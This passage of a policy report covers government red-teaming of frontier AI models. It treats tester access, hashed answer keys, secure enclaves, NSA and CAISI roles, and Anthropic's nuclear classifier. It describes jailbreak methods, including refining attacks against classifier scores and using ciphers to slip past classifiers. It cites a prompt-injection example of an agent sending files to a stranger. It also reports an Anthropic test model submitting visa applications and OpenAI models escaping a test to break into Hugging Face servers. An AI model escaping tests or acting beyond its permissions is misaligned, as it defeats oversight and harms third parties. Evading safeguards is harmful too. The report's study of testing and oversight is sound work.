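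AISI published its own findings on GPT-5.5, including the six-hour jailbreak and the fact that AISI could not check the final safeguards, The Decoder reported. OpenAI had disclosed the same problem, so readers could compare both accounts of the test.

### The ladder of access

Anthropic and OpenAI both gave government testers much more access than customers get, and both credited this access for some of the results. Anthropic supplied versions of its models that ranged from unprotected to fully protected, so the testers could build an attack that worked on the unprotected model and then adapt it to stronger defences. They could also see the classifiers' scores, which ordinary users can't. If the score dropped after they reworded a request, they knew the change had helped, even if the request still failed.

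Anthropic also gave the testers its design documents, a record of known vulnerabilities and its exact list of prohibited requests, so they could go straight to the likely weak points. Anthropic did not trace each flaw to a particular kind of access, but the jailbreaks the testers tailored to its defences would have been much harder to develop without knowing what those defences were. OpenAI let AISI read the reasoning its monitoring models wrote before reaching a verdict, which made the models' mistakes easier to find. OpenAI acknowledged that an attacker without such access would have had much more difficulty discovering some of the failures.

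These tests therefore roughly measure how well the safeguards would hold up against someone who had learned how they work, perhaps from a leak or a former employee. That is a reasonable standard if the attacker might be a foreign intelligence service, but it does not show how likely an ordinary criminal is to succeed.

The table arranges the main kinds of access from least to most.

| What the testers get | What they can find | What it risks |
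| --- | --- | --- |
| The public interface | Jailbreaks and hijackings that work on the product as sold | Little for the company, but refusals and usage limits may hide what the model can do |
| A model without safeguards | What the model could do for someone who got past the safeguards | A dishonest tester, or a thief, could use it for a real attack |
| Design documents, logs and classifier scores | Gaps in the safeguards, and company claims that its own records do not support | A leak would help attackers, and logs may contain customers' private conversations |
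| The weights, or tools that work directly on them | Hidden behaviour, and abilities that training has suppressed | Theft of the model, or of the methods behind it |
| A copy inside a classified facility | How the model handles questions that the government cannot show the company | The company cannot see how the agency uses the copy, and its engineers may be unable to see the results |

These levels of access are only loosely ordered, since a tester can have detailed documents without the weights, or the weights without any documents. Charnock and colleagues treat access to the model, information about it and time to test it as three separate things, and a company can provide a lot of one while limiting another. Someone who gets a model without safeguards for three days may learn less than someone who gets the public version for three months.

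Most outside evaluators have only *black-box access*, which means they can send the model inputs and read its outputs but cannot look inside it, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). Black-box testing can find a dangerous ability but is poor at ruling one out, because evaluators can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. Charnock and colleagues report that it has also proved unreliable for detecting backdoors.

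*Grey-box access* also gives testers a limited view of the model's internals. For example, they may see the probability that the model assigned to each possible next word. These probabilities let them estimate more directly how often the model gives a dangerous answer, while a tester who sees only the outputs may have to ask the same question hundreds of times. Testers may also be able to train the model further on their own examples, which can bring out abilities that safety training had suppressed. Outsiders can also use the probabilities to work out some details of the model's size and architecture, which is a risk for the company.

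With *white-box access*, testers can examine and alter every part of the model, including its internal activity as it processes an input. They can find harmful behaviour that they would not find by questioning the model. But they might also reconstruct parts of the model, so companies have reason to be wary of granting this access.

The testers may not need their own copy of the model. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) describes "de facto white-box" access, in which testers can run any process they like on the model without copying its weights. The company can provide this access through an interface to its own servers or on site at its offices. Both arrangements protect the weights better than sending out a copy would, but they do not suit an agency that wants to keep its tests secret from the company.

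Charnock and colleagues suggest black-box access for a minor update and grey-box access for a model that is significantly more capable than the last. They would reserve white-box access for a very large jump in ability, for a release decision that depends on the result, or for cases where technical protections make it safe enough. This scheme is sensible for measuring capability but fits vulnerability testing less well, because a minor update to a product's code can introduce a serious flaw without making the model more capable.

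Testing in classified environments is the least publicly documented arrangement. CAISI's agreements support it, but NIST has not said which companies' models have been tested this way, or whether their weights were moved into a classified facility. Such a facility is useful when the questions put to the model are themselves secret, as they may be in nuclear matters, where Anthropic has worked with the US Department of Energy on a classifier. It protects the government's secrets, but it requires the company to move its model weights, which are its most valuable property, onto government premises, or at least to provide a connection to them there.

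### Hashed answer keys

An agency's test questions and a company's model may both be secret. If the agency sends its questions through the company's usual interface, the company's computers receive them in readable form. The company might accidentally train on them, which would inflate later models' scores. The questions can also reveal information, since asking about a particular component suggests that it is important. If the company instead gives the agency the model's weights, the company bears the risk of a leak. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing methods do too little to protect the evaluator's privacy in particular.

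One proposal is to hide the answers with a *hash function*, which turns any text into a string of characters of fixed length. The same text always gives the same string, but changing a single letter gives a completely different one, and there is no practical way to recover the text from the string. Websites use hashes to check passwords without storing the passwords themselves.

Bricman (2023), in *Hashmarks*, proposed using hashes for tests on subjects such as bioterrorism. Several experts write questions and answers, and hash the answers before sending both to an organiser. The organiser passes the questions to the other experts, who hash their own answers in the same way. Matching hashes show that the experts agree, so the organiser keeps the question without learning the answer. The organiser then publishes the questions with the hashed answers. A company can put the questions to its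 model, hash the replies and count the matches. It learns which replies were right, but not the answers that its model failed to produce.

The method works only for short answers with one exact form, such as the standard name of a chemical, because a correct answer spelled differently would count as wrong. Someone can also find the answer by hashing plausible guesses until one matches, which takes at most two tries for a yes-or-no question.

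Bricman's main defence is to make hashing slow, at about one minute per guess on one core of an ordinary processor. He also mixes the question into each hash, so that nobody can reuse one list of hashed answers for every question. One core would take about a week to try 10,000 chemical names, but 1,000 cores would take about ten minutes, so the delay offers little protection against a well-funded state. An AI model could shorten the search further by putting the most likely guesses first.

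The more basic problem for an intelligence agency is that the questions are public. The agency also cannot be sure from the results that the model answered as well as it could. When a company runs the test itself, the agency has to trust the company's reported score.

### Secure enclaves

A *secure enclave* is a protected area of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner cannot read. It can hide a test's questions as well as its answers. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that uses an enclave, which in simplified form works as follows.

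1. The chip's manufacturer builds secret numbers into the chip, which uses them to create a digital signature. The manufacturer publishes a certificate so that anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.
2. The company or the tester rents a machine with such a chip and starts the software that both have agreed to use. The chip encrypts everything in the enclave's memory with a temporary key that never leaves the hardware.
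3. The chip produces a signed hash of the software it is running. Each side compares this with the hash of the software it agreed to, and sends nothing unless they match.
4. The company sends in its model and the tester sends in the questions, both over encrypted connections. Each side also supplies code, which the other reviews. Either may black out parts of its code, provided that the hidden parts use only operations from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
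5. When both sides have approved, the enclave runs the test and releases the result to whoever they agreed should receive it. It then shuts down and destroys the key.

The third step is the crucial one because encryption alone would not keep the tester's questions secret if the software inside the enclave copied them and sent them to the company.

The first trial, in 2024, used a public model and public data in place of secret ones. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops software for this purpose, worked with staff from AISI and Anthropic to test GPT-2, an old model, on five rows of a biology dataset. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) reports that the process took 28 minutes, with everyone on a call together. Moving the data and running the test took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and the participants spent the rest of the time preparing and approving the computation.

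Google DeepMind took part in the first trial with real secrets, which it announced in August 2026. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models. A research institute called AVERI tested it with unreleased questions from MLCommons, an industry group that produces benchmarks, on subjects including cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tested it with its own secret questions about harmful content. Google could not see the questions or the model's replies, and the testers could not see the weights, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

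The trial showed that two organisations can do this with material they want to protect, but it fell short of the full scheme in ways that would concern an intelligence agency. Some of Google's code for running the model was proprietary, and removing it would have taken too much engineering, so the testers could not inspect all of the code or confine it to the approved list. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Google also supplied the cloud computers and the service that checked the chip's signature. An enclave's protection depends on the cloud provider and the chip's manufacturer not colluding against the user, and here the cloud provider was also the company whose model was being tested.

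These protections may well be good enough to keep test questions out of a company's training data. But an agency with secret questions would probably want a different cloud provider and a way to inspect all the code. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) nevertheless see the method as especially important for cybersecurity tests and tests by government bodies.

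Another limit is that the trial used only one graphics processor. The largest models need many, and a cluster must also protect the connections between its processors. Speed is less of a concern because the encryption slows computing by less than 5%. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review were the main bottleneck.

An enclave runs code that both sides have approved beforehand, so it is better suited to measuring a model against a fixed set of questions. Even a perfect enclave would not have found the flaws in ChatGPT Agent, because CAISI's testers found them by exploring the product and revising their interpretation of what they had seen. If a test in an enclave reveals a weakness, the company cannot repair it without knowing what caused it, so the agency has to choose between keeping its question secret and getting the model fixed.

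In March 2026 CAISI signed an agreement with OpenMined to research methods for evaluations in which the data, the model or the questions must stay confidential. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) lists national security among the possible reasons for confidentiality. NIST did not announce any test of a company's model under the agreement.

### More than 40 evaluations

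By May 2026, CAISI had agreements with five companies and had completed more than 40 evaluations. If all the evaluations took place after the first agreements in August 2024, CAISI completed an average of about two a month.

That is a substantial programme for a small centre, but the count is weak evidence of how secure the models are. It includes tests from before and after release, and NIST did not give separate figures. A few days of testing through a public interface and several months of testing a company's prototypes could each count as one evaluation. Some evaluations may have measured only dangerous capabilities and not looked for vulnerabilities. NIST also did not say how many flaws the testers found, how many the companies repaired, or how often CAISI checked the repairs.

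US officials did not say which models CAISI had tested or what had changed in the renegotiated agreements, according to Mediafax's *SUA vor testa modelele AI înainte de lansare*. Some of that information comes from the companies. OpenAI, for example, confirmed that it had given GPT-5.5 to the US government for national security testing before releasing it.

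## Which body should lead an investigation

CAISI, a civilian body, ran those evaluations under its own agreements with the companies. A month after NIST announced the total, Executive Order 14409 set up a second route for testing frontier models and gave the NSA director the central decision in it. Both routes still exist, so the United States has both a civilian lead and an intelligence lead.

The lead body has a large say in what to test, who joins the team and who sees the results. Suppose a tester finds that a hidden instruction makes an agent send a user's files to a stranger. A standards body would normally tell the developer. An intelligence agency would probably tell the developer too, but it might first check whether any foreign ministry uses the same agent, because it could use the flaw to spy on that ministry.

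### A civilian centre with security agencies on the team

In November 2024 CAISI, then named the US AI Safety Institute, set up and chaired the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members as the NSA and other parts of the Defense Department; the Department of Homeland Security and its agency CISA; the Department of Energy and ten of its laboratories; and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026 more than 10 agencies were taking part.

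The members lend CAISI their specialists and equipment, and they develop tests and carry out red teaming together. Their subjects include nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, hacking, critical infrastructure and conventional military uses. CAISI deals with the company and can call in whichever agency knows the subject, so the company doesn't have to negotiate with each agency.

According to slides that NIST (2026) presented in March, CAISI and the companies it has agreements with share results confidentially, and the companies waive their terms of service so that CAISI may jailbreak their models and probe them for security problems. CAISI has a similar agreement with Britain's AISI.

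The slides also describe a tool CAISI built to attack agents automatically. It tries attacks, refines the more successful ones, and measures how much of this effort it takes to break each model. Work like this needs skill and computing power, but not necessarily secret intelligence.

One of the TRAINS taskforce's stated goals is to pass its findings to the national security agencies for use in their own missions. NIST did not say whether those missions include offensive hacking. A company that prefers CAISI because it is civilian therefore cannot assume that what CAISI learns will stay within CAISI.

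Britain also puts civilians in charge. AISI deals with the companies and runs the tests, and the cyber and defence bodies are its partners. The British arrangement is looser than TRAINS, at least in public. TRAINS has a chair and a list of member agencies, whereas AISI is linked to those bodies through partnerships and staff, such as its interim director, who came from GCHQ. One partner, the Laboratory for AI Security Research, includes private organisations. That suits it to general research on attacking and defending AI, but a company might be less willing to let it handle an unreleased model.

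AISI's record is probably the best evidence that a civilian body can lead this work. AISI developed a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5's safeguards against malicious hacking with only six hours of expert effort, and hacking is the subject where an intelligence agency could claim the biggest advantage.

But a civilian centre may not be independent. In October 2026 the Trump administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which cited The Information. They would answer to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, and to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A White House official attributed the plan to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* cites two former officials who said the White House had asked CAISI's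 leaders to report to it informally. Critics feared that the White House might alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more attention and money.

### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

CFR's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* notes that the Biden administration had routed the testing of frontier models through NIST. Section 3 of the June 2026 order instead gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to set up a new programme. It lists NIST only among those they had to consult, and the text the White House published does not mention CAISI.

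Clause (a) calls for a classified process for testing how good AI models are at hacking. The officials must also choose the threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes this determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and others. The agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company is not guaranteed to see its own results.

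The clause does not make entirely clear what the director determines. Read literally, it lets the director choose the threshold, and a later clause says only that developers may ask "the Federal Government" whether a particular model meets it. Most readers think the director decides both the threshold and whether a model meets it. Ropes & Gray, a law firm that advises AI companies, describes the NSA as a gatekeeper. The firm also points out that developers may not know in advance whether their models qualify, and that the public cannot comment on the criteria, although it usually can when a federal agency sets a standard.

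Clause (b) describes a voluntary framework. A developer can ask whether a model still under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government can also choose those partners together. These partners get the model early, mainly so that organisations such as banks and utilities can strengthen their defences before attackers have similar tools.

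The government can have access to a model for up to 30 days before its release to partners. The public release may come later, so the government may see the model well over a month before ordinary customers do. The clause makes access subject to requirements on confidentiality, security, insider risk, intellectual property, use and non-disclosure, but leaves all the details to the framework, which the White House had not published by September. The clause also doesn't specify what the government should do with the model in that time. Testers could look for ways to hijack it or simply measure how well it hacks.

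Under clause (c), nothing in section 3 authorises compulsory licensing, preclearance or permits for AI models. The government can still act under other laws, as it did when it put an export control on Anthropic.

The choice of lead helps explain some gaps in the programme. Its benchmark covers only hacking. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* reports that the White House told developers in August that the testing would exclude open-weight models, which anyone can download. CAISI already tests such models, including Chinese ones. Foreign developers may also stay away because, as Ropes & Gray argues, their governments might object to them handing a model to an American signals intelligence agency.

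### The NSA and the Super Intelligence Force

A second document from June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), comes closer to a mandate for investigating vulnerabilities. It directs the NSA's AI centre and several departments to form partnerships with willing companies within 120 days. The partners may share threat intelligence, hold joint red-team exercises and carry out security research that companies could not do alone. The agencies may also help companies vet their staff and protect their data centres. The memorandum does not mention the Commerce Department, which includes CAISI.

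The same document directs the agencies to make the most advanced models available to their own staff "without delay". The NSA therefore tests models and is also eager to use them. In August, its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference in Bethesda, Maryland, "We want access to all the models." Defense One noted that "access" could mean an ordinary account on a company's service, a copy on government computers, or a model supplied for security testing. Kosiba did not say which companies were involved or whether any had given the agency an unreleased model, so his statement does not show how much access the NSA already had.

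The intelligence agencies gained a larger role in policy when President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force". He announced it on 4 October, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). Its chair is Jay Clayton, who oversees the US intelligence agencies as Director of National Intelligence. The three vice chairs are Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. The intelligence agencies had been seeking a larger role in evaluating models, according to a Washington Post report cited in Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI*.

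The group adopted its charter on 15 October. The White House did not release the charter in advance, but Politico obtained a copy, and *Trump formirao posebne "Snage za superinteligenciju"*, from the Croatian news site N1, summarises it. The NSA is a member. The group will run for 120 days, until mid-February 2027, but the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, can extend this or transfer the group's functions to another agency. The charter holds the AI companies ultimately responsible for the risks of their models and gives the federal government the job of understanding the changes and enforcing the law.

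The Super Intelligence Force, which is not a testing body, has so far mostly divided up tasks. It set up committees on incident reporting, critical infrastructure and law enforcement, and put the investor David Sacks in charge of a study of AI risks, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. Michael is to review how companies warn the government of "breaches, hacks, jailbreaks, and other issues" and develop better ways to do so. The charter also proposes examining whether the law should require such warnings, according to media reports cited in Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

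That assignment matters for joint investigations because many of them will begin with a warning from a company. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the group's first incident involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The group's leaders then told all AI companies that they would not tolerate late notification. A Pentagon official is now designing the channel through which Anthropic would report its jailbreaks, while the Pentagon and Anthropic are fighting in court. A company in that position may report what it has to but is unlikely to volunteer much more.

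### Money and staff

CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. AP estimates that CAISI's British counterpart has about eight times as much, which would be roughly $80 million a year. The NSA's budget is secret. None of the three publishes how many people work on joint investigations, so their staff can only be compared roughly.

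CAISI has trouble keeping directors and recruiting staff, as well as too little money. Its director lost the job within days in April, the next one resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since been running the centre as well. Kratsios told a House hearing that government struggles to recruit expert testers because companies pay them much more. A bill in Congress would give CAISI a permanent legal basis and $20 million a year, though its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million.

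The NSA is among the US government agencies with the most technical cyber talent, according to *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide by Horizon, which places technical experts in federal offices. The bodies meant to advise the NSA's director are much weaker. The Office of the National Cyber Director has a few dozen staff and had recently lost some of its AI specialists when the guide appeared in June. CISA had lost about a third of its workforce in a year and was on its third acting director. These bodies can advise the NSA's director, but they would struggle to repeat the agency's tests and catch a mistake.

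### The case for intelligence leadership

The case for letting an intelligence agency lead is based on what it knows, whom it employs and where it can work. Each of these advantages comes with a problem.

An agency that tracks foreign hackers can direct testers to the attacks that serious opponents are likely to use. Without that help, a civilian team might spend weeks on attacks that no such opponent would bother with. If the agency leads, it can also act on intelligence that is too sensitive to share.

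The agency can contribute what it knows without leading the test, though. The NSA belongs to TRAINS, and its AI centre works with CAISI on evaluations, according to reporting that Horizon cites. The published accounts of CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent contain no sign that secret intelligence played any part.

The NSA's expertise is also concentrated in hacking and foreign states. The government's main expertise on nuclear weapons is in the Department of Energy, and the National Institutes of Health know more about disease. A jailbreak that helps someone make a pathogen may be more dangerous than one that helps them break into a bank, yet section 3's benchmark would not register it. Other serious flaws have little to do with national security. If one patient can get a medical AI model to reveal another's records, patients need protection even if no foreign state is interested. Amos Toh of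 the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute, told AP that treating model safety as a national security matter was overshadowing consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

A defender of the order could fairly reply that the programme in section 3 is about hacking, so it makes sense for hacking specialists to run it, and that other agencies can still run programmes on biology or privacy. This is a weaker reason to make the NSA the lead for model vulnerabilities in general, because testers often do not know what harm a weakness could cause until they have explored it.

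The NSA already employs many people who have security clearances and know how to attack computer systems. CAISI would have to hire or borrow such people while it is struggling to keep a director. This is the strongest practical argument for having the NSA lead work that has to start next month.

But the NSA's specialists have other uses for the models. The agency has been trying out Anthropic's Mythos to test the defences of US military networks and to see how well the model finds weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, according to a New York Times report that Defense One cites. Parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to a later version, Mythos 5, because of the export-control dispute. The agency therefore has an interest in getting models early and in staying on good terms with the companies.

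Early access depends on covered status, so an agency that wants all the models has a reason to set the threshold low. Testers might also be tempted to keep using a model they had received for a test, unless the unpublished rules on "use" prevent it. Under the memorandum, agencies must ensure that no company can materially change an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The purpose is to stop a company from switching off or weakening a tool in wartime, but the company may also need permission to make security repairs to a copy that the NSA or the military relies on.

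The conflict does not always work against the public. The NSA wants its own AI agents to resist hijacking, and it does not want a backdoor in a model it runs on military networks. As a customer, it has a strong reason to get such weaknesses fixed. Its interests are more divided when a weakness also exists in models that foreign targets use, or when a safeguard that protects the public hinders its own hacking.

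The NSA has the buildings and computers that classified tests require, but so do other bodies. The Energy Department's three nuclear weapons laboratories have classified facilities and experts on weapons of mass destruction, and the department's laboratories were the first to host frontier models in classified settings, according to Horizon. The need for a secure building is therefore a reason to involve an agency that has one, but not necessarily the NSA.

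The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it. If the benchmark is faulty, the people who built it would have to find the fault themselves. They might, for example, overestimate a model because its training data contained solutions to some of the test problems. An outside team would look for this, but it can't because the test is secret.

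Plenty of public bodies combine the two roles, but doing so is a much more serious weakness under section 3 because all the usual checks are missing. A food safety agency may set a limit for a contaminant and then decide whether a shipment exceeds it, but the limit is public, other laboratories can measure the same shipment, and the importer can usually appeal. Under section 3, the threshold is secret, a developer may not see the assessment, and the order states that it creates no rights enforceable in court.

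A mistaken decision by the NSA would matter less than it would in a licensing system, because a company can decline to take part and release its model anyway. But if the NSA wrongly decides that a model falls below the threshold, hospitals and utilities may lose the head start that trusted partners are supposed to get, and if it wrongly decides that a model is covered, a company that cooperates may delay a release needlessly.

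On balance, the NSA's advantages are good reasons to include it in an investigation but weaker reasons to have it lead. The NSA has enough skilled people today and no civilian body in Washington does, though Congress could narrow that gap by paying for more testers at CAISI. OpenAI and others in the industry have argued for keeping evaluation in a civilian agency. They have an interest in the outcome, since a small centre that works by agreement is an easier partner than a spy agency, but the argument does not depend on their motives.

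### An independent assessor

A third arrangement would put another body between the company and the agency. The Federation of American Scientists proposes using federally funded research and development centres, which are laboratories that outside organisations run for the government under long-term contracts. It names four candidates:

- MITRE's National Security Engineering Center
- the Center for Communications and Computing at the Institute for Defense Analyses
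- MIT's Lincoln Laboratory
- Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute

The Defense Department would designate qualified centres to assess models, and cleared federal agencies would make the final decision. The federation compares this to FedRAMP, the government's approval process for cloud services, in which assessors check a service's security before federal agencies rely on it.

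These centres have secure buildings and technical staff, and have worked on AI and cybersecurity before. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the companies whose models they would assess. The Software Engineering Institute also houses CERT/CC, which coordinates the handling of software flaws. The federation's proposal is about measuring hacking ability, but a centre with CERT/CC's experience could also help investigate vulnerabilities.

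The centres would be more independent of the companies than of the government. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose them, and it already has contracts with them. The federation considers the centres' relationships with the agencies an advantage because the centres could start quickly. Those relationships might also make a centre reluctant to tell the NSA that its benchmark is wrong.

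The proposal would also solve only part of the problem of combined roles. An assessor could find that the NSA's test gives unreliable scores, or that a particular model's score is too high. But if the NSA still chose the threshold and made the final decision, a badly chosen threshold would remain unless the assessor's job included reviewing it. The federation accepts that an extra body would take more time and money but considers this manageable. Time may be the harder constraint, because the assessor would have to work within a window of at most 30 days, which is already short for serious testing.

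The federation's second, simpler recommendation is that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners, in consultation with the NSA and CISA. A bank or a hospital currently cannot tell whether it qualifies for early access, or why a competitor got it. Criteria based on what an organisation does would reveal little to an attacker, and NIST could publish them even if the hacking threshold stayed secret.

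The September accord between Trump and the AI companies relies on a different kind of outsider, an auditor whom the company hires. Such an auditor is independent of the intelligence agencies but depends on the company for payment and access. AP notes that companies can limit what outside evaluators see and can stop using them. The federation's centres could also use secret threat intelligence and take part in classified tests, which an auditor without cleared staff cannot do.

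The administration came to this idea late. Officials had distrusted many of the best-qualified evaluators because of their ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good and whose supporters generally favour slowing AI down. Eastland reported in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that Sacks had dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience". Evaluators who hold strong views about AI may well have blind spots, but so may a company's own staff or an intelligence agency. Letting several teams test the same model would protect against bias better than excluding one of them.

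Kupor has suggested that auditors could report to a company's board while government officials keep the ability to check the company's claims. He said in October that the government would not just "sit around and wait for the companies to tell us they've done their work", according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. To check an auditor's work, the government needs testers who could have done that work themselves. It would still have to decide whether to pay for testers at CAISI or rely on those it already has at the NSA.

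## What information companies and governments have to share

Whichever organisation leads an investigation will need information that others have reasons not to share. Companies and agencies have still found ways to share some of what they know while protecting the rest.

### From agencies to companies

Agencies can give companies *threat intelligence*, information about attackers such as who they are, which servers and accounts they use, and what they have tried elsewhere. They can also share secret technical knowledge, such as which facts would most help someone trying to build a weapon.

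Threat intelligence is most useful when it is specific. OpenAI and Anthropic already know that foreign states would like to steal their models. If an agency gave them a list of the servers that one hacking group rents, they could search their logs for those servers the same afternoon. But if the agency found the servers by reading the group's messages, the group may guess that its messages are being read when the companies start blocking the servers. It will then change how it communicates, and the agency will lose its source.

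One remedy is to give some of the company's employees security clearances. They can then read the full report in an approved place, but they can't repeat it to colleagues who don't have clearances. A cleared engineer may therefore have to ask for an urgent change to a product without saying why. Also, US agencies normally give clearances only to citizens, and many AI engineers come from other countries.

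The other remedy is a sanitised summary, which leaves out whatever would reveal the source. Intelligence agencies sometimes put one at the bottom of a classified report, below a "tear line", so that the reader can pass that part on. The summary might list the servers but leave out how the agency found them. The public warning about distillation that CISA, the NSA and the FBI issued in September 2026 was broadly this kind of document, and it described patterns for companies to look for in their accounts.

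An agency can share a summary of its intelligence much faster than it can get company staff cleared to read the original, but the summary is harder to evaluate. A company that receives a list of suspicious servers may not know whether the agency is nearly certain or making a reasonable guess. If the company blocks them all, it may cut off legitimate customers who rent space on the same machines.

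### The nuclear classifier

The best public example of an agency sharing secret technical knowledge comes from the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that maintains the country's nuclear weapons. Anthropic can see what people ask Claude about nuclear physics but does not know enough to judge reliably which questions are dangerous. The NNSA knows what someone trying to build a bomb would need to ask, though much of that knowledge is classified.

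The NNSA began red teaming Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024 and later moved on to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). After about a year of testing, Anthropic and the NNSA started building a classifier to pick out worrying conversations about nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes how they built it.

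1. The NNSA used what it had learned from red teaming to write a list of indicators that separate questions about developing weapons from questions about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's team to read it.
2. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier that could label conversations as they happened.
3. The NNSA supplied some example prompts, and Anthropic used them to generate hundreds of artificial ones, some worrying and some harmless. It ran the classifier on these and sent the NNSA the results.
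4. The NNSA checked whether the classifier's scores matched the correct labels. Anthropic made changes in response, and the two sides repeated the process.

Anthropic did not want to hand its users' conversations to a national security agency, so it used artificial prompts, more than 300 of them according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Neither side needed a secure enclave, because neither had to send the other the material it most wanted to protect.

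In the test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the queries about nuclear weapons and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. All the errors were missed weapons queries, so the 5.2% of weapons queries it missed made up 3.8% of the whole set. About 73% of the queries (3.8 ÷ 5.2) were therefore about weapons.

A set of about 300 prompts would therefore have contained only about 80 harmless ones. The lack of false alarms is encouraging, but a classifier that wrongly flagged almost 4% of harmless prompts would still flag none of 80 about one time in 20.

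Even a very low rate of false alarms matters because so few real conversations are about building nuclear weapons. Suppose that one conversation in 100,000 is dangerous and that the classifier wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000. Out of 10 million conversations, it would catch about 95 of the 100 dangerous ones but also flag about 10,000 harmless ones. A person or another program would have to sort through all the flagged conversations.

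When Anthropic tried the classifier on a portion of Claude's real traffic, events in the Middle East had people talking about nuclear weapons, and the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations that were only about the news. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's red teamers, who did not know it was running. Anthropic gave no error rates for real traffic.

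The test shows that the classifier learned to apply the NNSA's distinctions to fairly clear examples. It is weaker evidence that the classifier can catch disguised requests, such as those government testers later made with ciphers and swapped characters when they attacked Anthropic's other classifiers. Anthropic also cannot check whether the NNSA left an important indicator off the list because it was too secret to share.

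The NNSA got a working safeguard into a commercial Anthropic product without giving the company its secrets, and Anthropic said it would share the approach with other developers. The method suits nuclear weapons because the physics changes slowly, so a list of indicators may be useful for years. But hackers can change their servers in a day, so an agency helping a company keep up with them would have to repeatedly clear new information for release.

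### From companies to agencies

Companies have information about flaws in their products, about incidents, and about customers who misuse their models. Governments often have no other way to get it.

Some incidents involve the government's own systems. On 8 October 2026, Anthropic told the State Department that one of its test models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form, one in May and the rest in August. The department had not processed any of them, and the model had not compromised the department's systems, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). The dates do not show when Anthropic noticed the applications, so the delay could have been in finding them or in reporting them.

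Companies have several reasons to be careful about reporting flaws to a government agency. A customer might sue if a company gives the government personal information. Someone might leak the details of a flaw before the company has repaired it, or the agency might want to exploit the flaw. The agency might also pass the report to a regulator that can fine the company.

An AI company's contract with a cloud provider or large customer may also restrict what the company can disclose about the systems they share. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026) advises developers to consider whether their agreements with partners need updating before joining the voluntary framework under Executive Order 14409.

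Companies sometimes disclose a great deal. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from an internal test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. OpenAI published a 37-page report in August and invited two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. The groups worked from about 1,300 transcripts of the AI agents' actions, according to *Complaint* (2026), which the advocacy group Protect Democracy filed in a lawsuit over government records. But OpenAI could hardly have kept the incident quiet, because Hugging Face had its own reasons to investigate. Companies can more easily stay silent about flaws they find before anyone has exploited them.

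### What the 2015 act protects

The main US law intended to reduce these fears is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, often shortened to CISA 2015 and easily confused with CISA, the agency. Sharing under the act is voluntary. The act protects companies that share *cyber threat indicators*, such as the address of a malicious server or a description of a software flaw, and *defensive measures*, such as a rule for blocking an attack.

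Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025) describes most of the protections in the table, and Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 through September 2026* (2026) describes the limits on regulatory use.

| What a company may fear | What the act does about it |
| --- | --- |
| A lawsuit for monitoring its own systems, or for sharing personal information related to a threat | Protects the company from liability if it follows the act's rules |
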